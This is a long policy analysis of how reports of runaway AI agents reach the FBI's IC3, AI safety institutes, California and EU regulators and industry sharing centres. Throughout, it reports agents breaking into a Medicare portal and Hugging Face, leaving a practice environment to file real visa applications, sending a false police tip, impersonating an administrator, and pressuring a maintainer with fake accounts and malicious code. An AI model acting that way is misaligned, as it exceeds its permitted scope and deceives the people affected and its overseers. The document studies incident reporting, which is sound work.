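In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

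This should have been an easy case for a national response team, because the target was a government system, the event was plainly a cybersecurity incident, and Australia has a capable national agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre. But the government had no report from the operator for about three months. The dates do not show when OpenAI realised what its agent had done. If the company knew in the summer, a duty on operators to report would have removed most of that delay. If it found out only in September, such a duty would have changed little, and the portal's own monitoring was the only realistic chance of catching the agent earlier.

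Neither CIRCIA nor NIS2 would clearly have helped. Both place the duty to report mainly on the organisation whose systems or services are affected, and that organisation has to notice the incident first. The foreign operator holds the logs but has no comparable duty to tell the victim's government. National teams could have passed a warning from Washington to Canberra within hours, but only if someone in Washington already had a warning to pass on.

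One of the three attempted break-ins that Cable and colleagues found in Transluce's data was on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The evidence in the study does not establish that this was the same event as the Medicare breach, so a careful analyst would keep two records with a possible link between them. Both events involve OpenAI's agents and Australian health data at about the same time. But the institute is a statistics agency, and a different body, Services Australia, runs Medicare's payments. The public records also contain no sign that the attempt on the institute succeeded, while the agent did get into the Medicare portal.

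National teams have a fairly strong mandate when a sighting involves a break-in, and the EU's rules on near misses give its teams the broadest one. Teams that have worked together for decades trust one another enough to share information they would not publish. That trust does not yet extend to wiki owners, who rarely know that a national team exists, or to AI companies abroad. The teams have the staff and sharing tools to compare traces, but they depend on others for the operator's logs.

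They could make up for some of this by looking for traces themselves. Records of the attempt on the Australian institute were public on urlquery.net for months before Cable and colleagues read them. A national team that searched such services for its own government's web addresses could have warned the institute without waiting for a report.

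## The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI's website for reporting online crime. It opened in May 2000 and has since received more than 10 million complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the 2024 total at 859,532 complaints.

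Fraud accounted for 45% of the complaints in 2025 and 85% of the losses. The FBI counts five types of complaint as cyber threats: ransomware, other malware, data breaches at organisations, networks of hijacked computers, and theft of phone numbers. Together these made up about 10,000 complaints, or 1% of the total.

### From a complaint to a case

People in any country may file a complaint about an online crime they believe has affected them, and they may also file for someone else. According to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, analysts review each complaint and pass it to police forces and partner agencies where appropriate. IC3 doesn't conduct investigations, and each agency decides whether to act on the complaints it receives.

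Analysts also combine related complaints into a single referral, which can turn many small losses into a case worth prosecuting. In December 2025, for example, Indian police working with the FBI broke up a call-centre network in Noida, near Delhi, that had cheated more than 600 Americans. Complaints to IC3 had linked $48.7 million in losses to the network, and the FBI says this encouraged Indian investigators to pursue it.

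IC3's Recovery Asset Team works much faster. When a victim reports a recent transfer, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million (58%) frozen.

In one of these incidents, the team matched two reports, as a clearinghouse would need to do. In March 2025, the team had an account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri received a fake email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to it. The next month, a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million, and the team searched its records and found that the money had gone to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the transfer.

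This worked because both cases involved the same account number, and IC3's form has a field for account numbers. The equivalent for agents might be a strange phrase or username that appears on two websites, but the form isn't designed to capture either.

### How IC3 counts AI

For 2025, the FBI introduced an "AI Related" label for any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. It counted 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses and often used fake celebrity videos or AI-written chat messages. Only 144 of the AI-related complaints fell under the five cyber-threat types, so the label provides very little information about agents.

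The label also depends on what complainants notice and choose to mention. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. But the definition is also broad enough to include someone who mentions asking a chatbot whether an email was genuine.

The published categories are incomplete too. Each complaint is supposed to have one crime type, and the AI label is available only after someone has selected a type. But the types listed for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496, almost 9,000 short of the total. For all complaints, the listed types add up to about 768,000, leaving about 240,000 unaccounted for. Someone looking for agents by category could miss a lot of complaints.

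### The teacher's complaint

Suppose the retired teacher with the gardening forum decides to tell the FBI. By now agents have written several thousand posts there. She has lost no money and has no idea who is responsible. The IC3 form has seven steps:

| Step | Information requested | What the teacher can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is filing | Whether she was the one affected | Yes |
| 2. Complainant | Contact details, and whether the target was a business | Her own details; the forum is a hobby |
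| 3. Financial transactions | Whether she sent or lost money, with accounts, dates and amounts | "No", leaving the rest blank |
| 4. Subjects | The offender's name, address, phone, email, website and internet address | Usernames and internet addresses |
| 5. Description | What happened, in up to 3,500 characters | A summary and a few of the strangest phrases |
| 6. Other information | Technical details, in up to 5,000 characters | Perhaps 25 lines of her server log |
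| 7. Signature | A statement that the information is true | Her name |

She can complete the form, since step 4 has no required fields. But even a username can point to the wrong person. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes the researchers who found the German wiki posts as saying that agents there posed as an administrator. They registered a name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one. A site owner who retyped that name into the form instead of pasting it would have lost a good clue and named the administrator as the suspect.

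The teacher cannot attach the posts, because IC3 accepts no files. The DOJ's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide to the form, tells victims that details of transactions and the scammer's contact details matter most, and that a long account of the scam isn't helpful. This advice suits someone who has just sent money to a scammer, but not the teacher, who has no transactions to report. Analysts would need the full text of the posts to match them with others.

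She also has nowhere to record how confident she is. Before submitting, she must confirm that her information is correct and acknowledge that she could be fined or imprisoned for giving false information. If she is cautious, she may leave out her guess that AI agents wrote the posts, and then her complaint might not get the AI label.

An analyst would probably file the complaint under "Other", the type for criminal or civil matters that don't fit elsewhere. That type held 20,031 complaints in 2025, 504 of them AI-related. A field office would be unlikely to take the complaint up, because there would be no money to freeze and no offender to pursue. But the FBI would keep it, and an investigator who later searched for one of the phrases might find it if the complainant had pasted that phrase into the form. The complainant might still have the rest, since IC3 also advises people to keep server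 logs and copies of web pages.

If she later found the same phrases on another website, she would have to file a new complaint and mark it as an update.

### What the FBI can offer, and to whom

IC3's main advantages are that people already use it and that it belongs to the FBI, which has field offices across the United States and staff abroad who work with foreign police. Police often send victims to IC3. In 2025 it received complaints from more than 200 countries, including 3,056 from Germany and 2,069 from Australia, so a German wiki owner could use it.

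The FBI can also get records that volunteers can't. US investigators can require a web host or cloud company to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and can renew that request once. They can then seek the records with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on which records they want. They could use these to identify the customer behind an internet address, and perhaps then to find an agent's instructions.

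But an agency has to open an investigation first, and IC3 can't make one do that. The dental clinic's complaint has a good chance of leading to an investigation because a thief broke into its computers, while the forum's has a poor chance because it is hard to identify a crime. The logs would often show whether there was a crime, but investigators generally need some reason to suspect one before they can demand the logs. The companies hosting the abandoned translation agent might never file a complaint.

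The number of voluntary complaints suggests that many people think filing with IC3 is worth the effort, although some may file only because their bank or the police told them to. Complainants get little in return. The FAQ says, "You will not hear from the IC3", although it also says someone will contact them if more information is needed.

The FBI can do better when it makes a particular effort. In Operation Level Up, it used complaint data to identify people who were being cheated in cryptocurrency investment scams. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. A similar call would have helped the moderator of the German wiki. But the FBI estimates that its calls saved victims about $226 million that year, and nobody could claim similar savings from warning the owners of small wikis.

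Britain has a similar service, Report Fraud, which recently replaced Action Fraud. The City of London Police runs it for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and passes reports to other forces for possible investigation. People can report by phone as well as online, which might help someone who can't tell what they have found. Action Fraud was unpopular for years, largely because many victims heard nothing useful after reporting, and the new service is meant to keep them better informed. It is still for fraud and cybercrime, so the teacher would have much the same difficulty with it.

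Restrictions on sharing also limit IC3's usefulness as a clearinghouse. Its privacy policy allows the FBI to give companies information from complaints when it needs their help with an investigation, usually without identifying the complainant. IC3 does not release details of individual complaints to the public, so volunteers such as the Swarmchasers could not find out from IC3 whether a phrase they had found also appears in the teacher's complaint. This restriction is reasonable because complaints contain personal information and untested accusations.

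An AI company whose agents had entered someone else's servers would have little reason to use the form. The FBI states in its privacy policy that it cannot guarantee confidentiality, and the form contains no offer of leniency for reporting. The company would do better to call its lawyers, who might well contact the FBI, though probably not through the form.

### Would a new category be enough?

The FBI could add a category for AI agents. In 2025 it added both a crime type for charity fraud and the AI label.

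Sorting the complaints need not cost much either. Suppose the new category attracted 10,000 complaints a year, about 1% of IC3's current total, and an analyst spent half an hour on each. That would take 5,000 hours, the work of roughly three full-time analysts. Many of the complaints would be false alarms, but the FBI could afford even several times that many analysts.

The category would have to be a crime type, because a label can only be added to a complaint that already has a crime type. If the FBI called it something like "unauthorised AI agent", people would have to know what they had seen before they could choose it. A vaguer name, such as "unexplained automated activity", would also invite complaints about ordinary spam, but it still seems better because it would give the teacher somewhere to put her report.

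The legal authorities cited in the form's privacy statement are laws on fraud, identity theft, computer crime and copyright, along with the FBI's general powers to investigate federal crimes and keep records. Those general powers might be broad enough to let the FBI store a report of harmless posts, but they would give it little reason to spend time on one.

A new category would let the FBI count how many people reported suspected agents, which would be useful. To match their reports much better, the FBI would also have to change the form to accept files and record exact phrases. It would still need a way to get the operator's logs and send the teacher a reply. Adding these capabilities would cost more, and some would turn IC3 into a different kind of organisation. A cheaper compromise would be for IC3 to forward such reports to a clearinghouse elsewhere, as it already forwards some complaints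 involving children to a specialist centre.

### The warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI used IC3's website to publish a warning about AI-enabled attacks. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Much of it concerns ARTEX, the attack program that a China-linked group used against more than 200 organisations. The FBI also lists about 100 internet addresses that attackers had used, and cautions that some may now belong to innocent users.

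The FBI's warning does not count incidents. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the warning also names no victims and that people still directed the attacks. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that the FBI announced no arrests and did not identify the attackers.

It isn't clear how much of this came from complaints to IC3. The FBI attributes its advice on recognising ARTEX to "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". Those reports may include complaints to IC3, but organisations also report directly to field offices, and IC3's ransomware statistics, for example, exclude reports made that way.

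An earlier FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, relied heavily on outside research and has numbered references for most of its main claims. Its count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels comes from researchers, and one of the campaigns it describes targeted banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. Complaints from the American public probably contributed little to that part of the picture.

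Repeating other people's findings also risks changing them. The November alert says a compromise at the software company ConnectWise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. But according to The Hacker News, Microsoft reported that the attackers' agents had tried to sign in to that many. A clearinghouse that recorded attempts as break-ins would overstate the damage.

The FBI's December warning lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as signs of an AI-enabled attack. OpenAI's agents did much the same at Hugging Face, so a company that followed the FBI's advice could detect runaway agents but would probably report them as criminals' tools.

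## AI safety institutes and government offices that take developers' reports

People who test AI agents for a living should be better than police analysts at recognising an agent that attacks without being told to. Britain and the United States employ such people in government institutes, which often examine powerful models before public release. Other government offices have begun asking developers to report what their own models have done wrong, and a few can require an answer. Almost all of these arrangements are only for AI companies, but California also accepts reports from members of the public, such as the retired teacher with the gardening forum.

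### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both later dropped "safety" from the name. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of NIST, the standards agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

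Their main job is to find out what advanced models can do, especially in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons, and to advise their governments. CAISSI also develops voluntary standards and is AI companies' main contact in the US government for testing. Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can fine a company, stop a release, or order anyone to hand over a model or its logs. Companies give them access by agreement. CAISSI and the NSA test some models before release under a June 2026 executive order, but this testing is also voluntary, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website.

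The institutes have used their access well. In 2025, for example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. This attack would have let someone control the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on other websites. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. Finding the attack took knowledge of both ordinary software and AI agents, which a clearinghouse's analysts would also need.

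Investigating a sighting is harder than running a test, because a tester chooses the agent's task and tools and can keep a full record of what it does, while an analyst may have only a page of odd posts without knowing which model wrote them. In the best-documented cases of 2026, companies, volunteers and METR matched the traces. The institutes may well have the skill to do the same, but they would need a supply of reports, and they have never been responsible for collecting those from the public.

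### What the October practices ask of companies

CAISSI's clearest role in reporting comes from the ten voluntary practices it published in October with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for developers and testers, but say they may also suit companies that deploy agents. In a press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses super intelligence to adopt them.

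Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that companies can share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. They can also wait as long as they like or not report at all, because the practices create no legal duty and therefore no binding deadline.

Because the reports go to three recipients, someone still has to combine them. If one developer writes to CAISSI and another writes to the NSA about the same swarm, nobody will notice the match until the two agencies compare their reports. Agencies that wrote a document together can presumably do that, but a shared inbox would be simpler.

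Bystanders appear in the practices only as people who might write to a company. One preparatory step says that a company should set up a channel for reports of control incidents and information from affected outsiders. Such a channel would have helped Helmut Leitner, the Austrian whose wikis OpenAI's agents used, only if he had known that the agents were OpenAI's. The teacher doesn't know whom to write to. If ten bystanders each guessed a different developer, ten companies would receive one report each and have little reason to pool them.

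The agencies also ask companies to decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, but leave a common scale for future work. Until there is one, a "moderate" incident at one company may be a "serious" one at another, so a table of all the reports would be hard to interpret.

Even the definition of an incident varies a little. In the practices, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company, but the NSA's press release describes actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A company that relied on the press release might not report agents passing notes to one another on an internal server, as OpenAI's did for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A clearinghouse would most want to hear about early signs like these.

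Some of the other practices Hoefer lists might help more than the reporting ones: tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of the root cause. A company with such records could answer a clearinghouse's question about a strange phrase or a stolen key, even if it had never volunteered a report.

### What NIST's workshop left unsettled

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, ten days before an agent first posted successfully on the German wiki. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. In early November NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621. The future work it lists includes sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence, and clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling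 cybersecurity incidents.

Chris Meserole, who directs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told the workshop that people confuse three activities: information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. His slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that all can learn. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has happened. The difference matters because a system built for formal notices requires the sender to know what happened and whether it qualifies, and most people who have a sighting know neither.

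Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity. According to the abstract of her talk in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the AI records contain too little about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting. If NIST ran it, companies would report to an agency that cannot punish them, much as pilots do with NASA. But NIST mostly writes standards and guidance, which is different work from following up thousands of reports a year.

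Other speakers explained why evidence is often missing. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that an investigation fails unless someone recorded the information needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour before the incident.

Incidents could go unreported when roles are unclear. If the travel firm's booking agent started probing an airline's website, the firm and the model's developer might each assume that the other was keeping the logs and would report the incident. A panel at the workshop discussed roles and responsibilities for agents, and one of the panellists worked on public policy at Hugging Face. Two months later, Hugging Face was trying to work out whose agents were on its servers.

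### Twenty visa applications

Sometimes only the developer can report an incident. Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic told the government about the applications and disclosed them publicly in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

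Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, since the model had instructions to work in a practice environment and left it. But the State Department would have seen only 20 unfinished forms among the millions of applications it handles each year. A clerk had no reason to suspect an AI agent, and a volunteer searching public websites could not have found the forms. Without Anthropic's report, there would have been no sighting to match with others.

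The other incidents Anthropic disclosed included a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew. An order to report at once would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two.

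*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

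### The Super Intelligence Force

Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the first action of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In early October the new task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and to fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

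The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It builds on a September accord that is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, centred on independent audits and internal controls. Only six companies have signed it, and neither Tencent nor the freelancer who abandoned the translation agent is a signatory.

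The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this gave the government until 12 February 2027 to settle how it should handle the technology. The members asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering subjects including "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

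At the same meeting, they asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI companies. This is broader and vaguer than the practices that the three agencies published a day later. For instance, Michael's system would cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak would not count as a control incident, because somebody directed the model to misbehave.

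According to Emergent, Michael was still discussing common reporting protocols with the companies in mid-November. On 3 December the task force met the accord's signatories again, and they agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that control standards and reviews by the companies' boards are due in January. These steps may prevent some incidents, but they don't give anyone a place to send reports.

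The auditors could still help a clearinghouse. An auditor with access to a company's logs could search them for a phrase from the German wiki and check whether the company had answered honestly. But the company hires the auditors, and its contract with them could forbid them to answer outsiders.

Companies have had mixed messages about what will happen if they report. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told The Information that he would use tools including export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). According to Emergent, the task force took a gentler approach in November, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials worried that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from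 sharing information.

This is only advice to agencies, which may follow it differently or not at all. It is also unclear which incidents the advice covers. A summary listed by Newsroom America describes the recommendations as concerning "cyberattack liability". That would probably cover a company that had suffered a break-in, but might not protect one whose own agent had filed visa applications or lied to the police.

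It would not stop prosecutors either. On 3 December the Justice Department said in published guidance that it would investigate and prosecute misconduct but would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department expects companies to detect problems quickly and fix them. Hoefer points out that a candid report can set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A prosecutor or a victim's lawyer would want all of that information.

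The FAA solved a similar problem in aviation by having NASA receive the reports. The Super Intelligence Force does roughly the opposite by including a regulator among its leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Michael and Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition. According to Emergent, the commission had already signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products, so companies would have good reason to be careful about what they report to the force.

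One argument for putting powerful people in charge is that companies may ignore a body that has no power over them. The visa applications are weak evidence that threats work, because Anthropic had already told the government about them when the task force issued its demand. A better test will be whether companies report embarrassing incidents that outsiders could not have discovered.

The task force is weakest on technical capacity. It is a committee of senior officials with many other duties, so CAISSI, the NSA or someone else would have to check and match the reports. CISA, which has the most experience receiving reports from outsiders, was not part of the project when it began. The mandate is also fragile because it depends on the president's continued interest, and it contains no provisions on bystanders.

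### Offices that receive reports by law

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have got loose, as Fischer and Presta note. California and the European Union do have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. Here is how those laws compare with the two federal requests:

| Rule or request | Who should report | Who receives the report | Time limit | What triggers it |
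|---|---|---|---|---|
| October practices | Developers and testers of highly capable agents, voluntarily | NIST, the NSA and CISA | None that binds anyone | A control incident or near miss |
| Task force's demand | AI companies, with no statute to compel them | The Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Rogue behaviour, breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, by law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | A "critical safety incident" |
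| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, by law | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | A "serious incident" |

SB 53 requires California's office, which is better known for coordinating the response to earthquakes and wildfires, to take reports from members of the public as well as from developers. The retired teacher could therefore report her sighting there. Under the law, a report includes the date, a short plain description and the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. She can supply the first two, but to give the reasons she would need to know that a frontier model was involved and what harm it had done.

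She would probably have to admit that it did not qualify. The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by a loss of control or by the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other case is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. Strange forum posts and 20 unfinished visa applications meet none of these conditions.

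Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met California's threshold for reporting. Similar laws in New York and Illinois will take effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours but essentially the same definition. The shorter deadline will make little difference if hardly anything has to be reported. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The New York and Illinois laws are an early sign of that.

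The California office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but doesn't have to. It can pass them to the federal government, the legislature, the governor and other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but starting in January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the details combined and anonymised. The summary could show whether reports were increasing, but it wouldn't help a volunteer find out whether anyone else had seen the same phrase.

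The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask developers questions that volunteers cannot get answered, as long as the questions concern the developers' duties under the AI Act. But the Act does not require the Office to publish the incident reports it receives.

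The Act's channel for serious incidents is for developers. Members of the public can complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the Act, but they would again need to know who was responsible. A German wiki owner with a page of odd posts would probably do better to write to the national response team.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, an early test of how the office treats a company that reports. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches,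 but its guidance isn't binding.

Other companies could conclude from this that they should report more fully next time, or that OpenAI might have avoided an investigation by saying nothing and relying on the narrow definition. Silence would still have been risky, because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and an investigation could have followed anyway. A developer would be more tempted to stay silent about an incident that only it knows about, such as the visa applications.

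Both laws give their offices a firm mandate, but only over a narrow set of events, and neither was written to handle a flow of small, uncertain sightings. The AI Office has the staff and powers to examine a developer's evidence, while California's office would probably need outside help to check a technical report.

### When the tester's own agent causes the sighting

The institutes run agents themselves, which creates a problem that California's emergency office does not have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October it published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*,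 and Anthropic published its own.

In this event, the institute was the operator, Anthropic was the developer and the maintainer was the bystander. Maintainers have good reason to fear such pressure. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor had planted it after spending years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts complained that the maintainer was working too slowly. Someone who knew that story and saw several new accounts pushing a piece of code would probably suspect a spy rather than the British government's AI testers.

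If the institute were the national clearinghouse and the maintainer sent it a report, its analysts would be investigating their own colleagues. They would have an interest in blaming the model, which would draw attention away from the decision to run it with internet access and without safeguards. Blaming the set-up would embarrass the institute and might make companies less willing to lend it unreleased models. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the set-up, because a badly designed test is easier to explain to customers than a badly behaved model.

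The two organisations' publications are somewhat reassuring. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than simply blaming the test. The institute also reran the scenario, which no victim could have done. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

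This is fairly good evidence that the model was not just confused about whether the target was real. But it comes from the organisation that would benefit from that conclusion, and an outsider would need access to the model to check it. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or only better at recognising a test. A clearinghouse that tried to explain a sighting by repeating it in a laboratory would face the same uncertainty.

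CAISSI could face a similar conflict. It tests models, helped write the practices for testers, and is one of the bodies testers are supposed to notify. If one of its own test agents got loose, CAISSI would in effect be reporting to itself, though the NSA and CISA could take over the case.

A clearinghouse could reduce the conflict by sending any case that might involve its own agents to another body, such as a different country's institute. Testers could also give the clearinghouse the dates, internet addresses and account names of their tests in advance. If the maintainer then reported the fake accounts, an analyst could look them up in minutes. The list would have to be confidential, because an attacker who saw it could imitate a test. It would also miss any accounts that an agent had created without reporting them, but testers could add most of those by checking the agent's logs after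 each test.

Even with these safeguards, both institutes have a weak mandate for this work. They can read reports sent to them, but they have no general duty to collect reports and no power to make a company answer questions. They probably have the strongest technical capacity of the government bodies, since their staff are used to reading agents' transcripts and working with unreleased models.

Trust in the institutes depends on who is reporting. AI companies trust them enough to give them access to their models, partly because the institutes cannot punish anyone. That access depends on the companies' goodwill, so the institutes are under the same pressure that METR admitted to when it drafted its report on OpenAI. Most website owners have probably never heard of either institute. CAISSI's link with the NSA could deter some of those who have, particularly outside the United States, because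 sending it server logs might seem much like sending them to an American intelligence agency.

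## Industry exchanges and information sharing centers

A company reluctant to tell the government about a runaway agent may be willing to tell other companies, which run similar systems and cannot fine it. US industries have exchanged security warnings this way since around 2000, mostly through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The US government plans an ISAC for AI. Technology companies have proposed an exchange called SAFE for incidents involving agents, and the largest AI developers already have their own information-sharing agreement.

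### How an ISAC works

A 1998 presidential directive encouraged critical infrastructure industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes them as central hubs where owners and operators of systems in fields such as water, finance and healthcare share data. Members usually pay a yearly fee, often based on their size, and accept rules on what they may pass on. Many centers use the Traffic Light Protocol, which lets a member choose how widely its report may be shared.

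Suppose a hospital notices an agent trying stolen passwords at machine speed. It sends the internet addresses and times of the attempts to its ISAC and asks the staff to leave out its name. An analyst compares the report with others, checks the addresses and sends members an alert that doesn't name the hospital. A second hospital finds the same addresses in its logs and writes back. The first report is confidential but not anonymous, in Wei and Heim's terms, so the analyst knows which hospital sent it and can phone to ask for the rest of the log.

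Removing the name from an alert protects a hospital because there are thousands of hospitals. It would protect a developer of very powerful AI models much less. If an alert described an unreleased model that had escaped from a hacking test, the other developers could probably guess whose it was.

Members keep sending reports only if they get something useful back. Denise Anderson, the head of the healthcare centre, says in Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* that "people have to see the value in the information that's being shared." Her centre sends threat alerts and daily reports, and was looking into whether AI could speed them up. Members can take a long time to see that value. The IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, acknowledges that people regarded ISACs as ineffective until fairly recently.

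The information can also stay inside the membership when others need it, as it did at first with the ILOVEYOU virus.

### The planned AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office, to share information about AI security threats with every critical infrastructure sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn others about threats such as self-directed malware or a flaw in a widely used model.

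On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and now its acting director, described the centre as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open. He knew of no launch date. Reporters who heard him that day gave slightly different accounts of his main worry. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that he worried the government would create a body that duplicated what industry was already doing in parallel. Cybersecurity Dive reported his concern that a badly designed government body would lead industry to set up a parallel one later.

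The second outcome came fairly close to happening. The AI-ISAC had apparently not opened by early December, sixteen months after the Action Plan. In August, a group of companies had proposed an exchange without waiting for it.

The AI-ISAC's purpose could narrow if AI is designated a critical infrastructure sector. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes an August report that proposes this designation, with CISA as the sector's lead agency. AI companies would then have a claim to an ordinary sector ISAC, set up mainly to protect their own models and data centres rather than to warn every other sector about AI.

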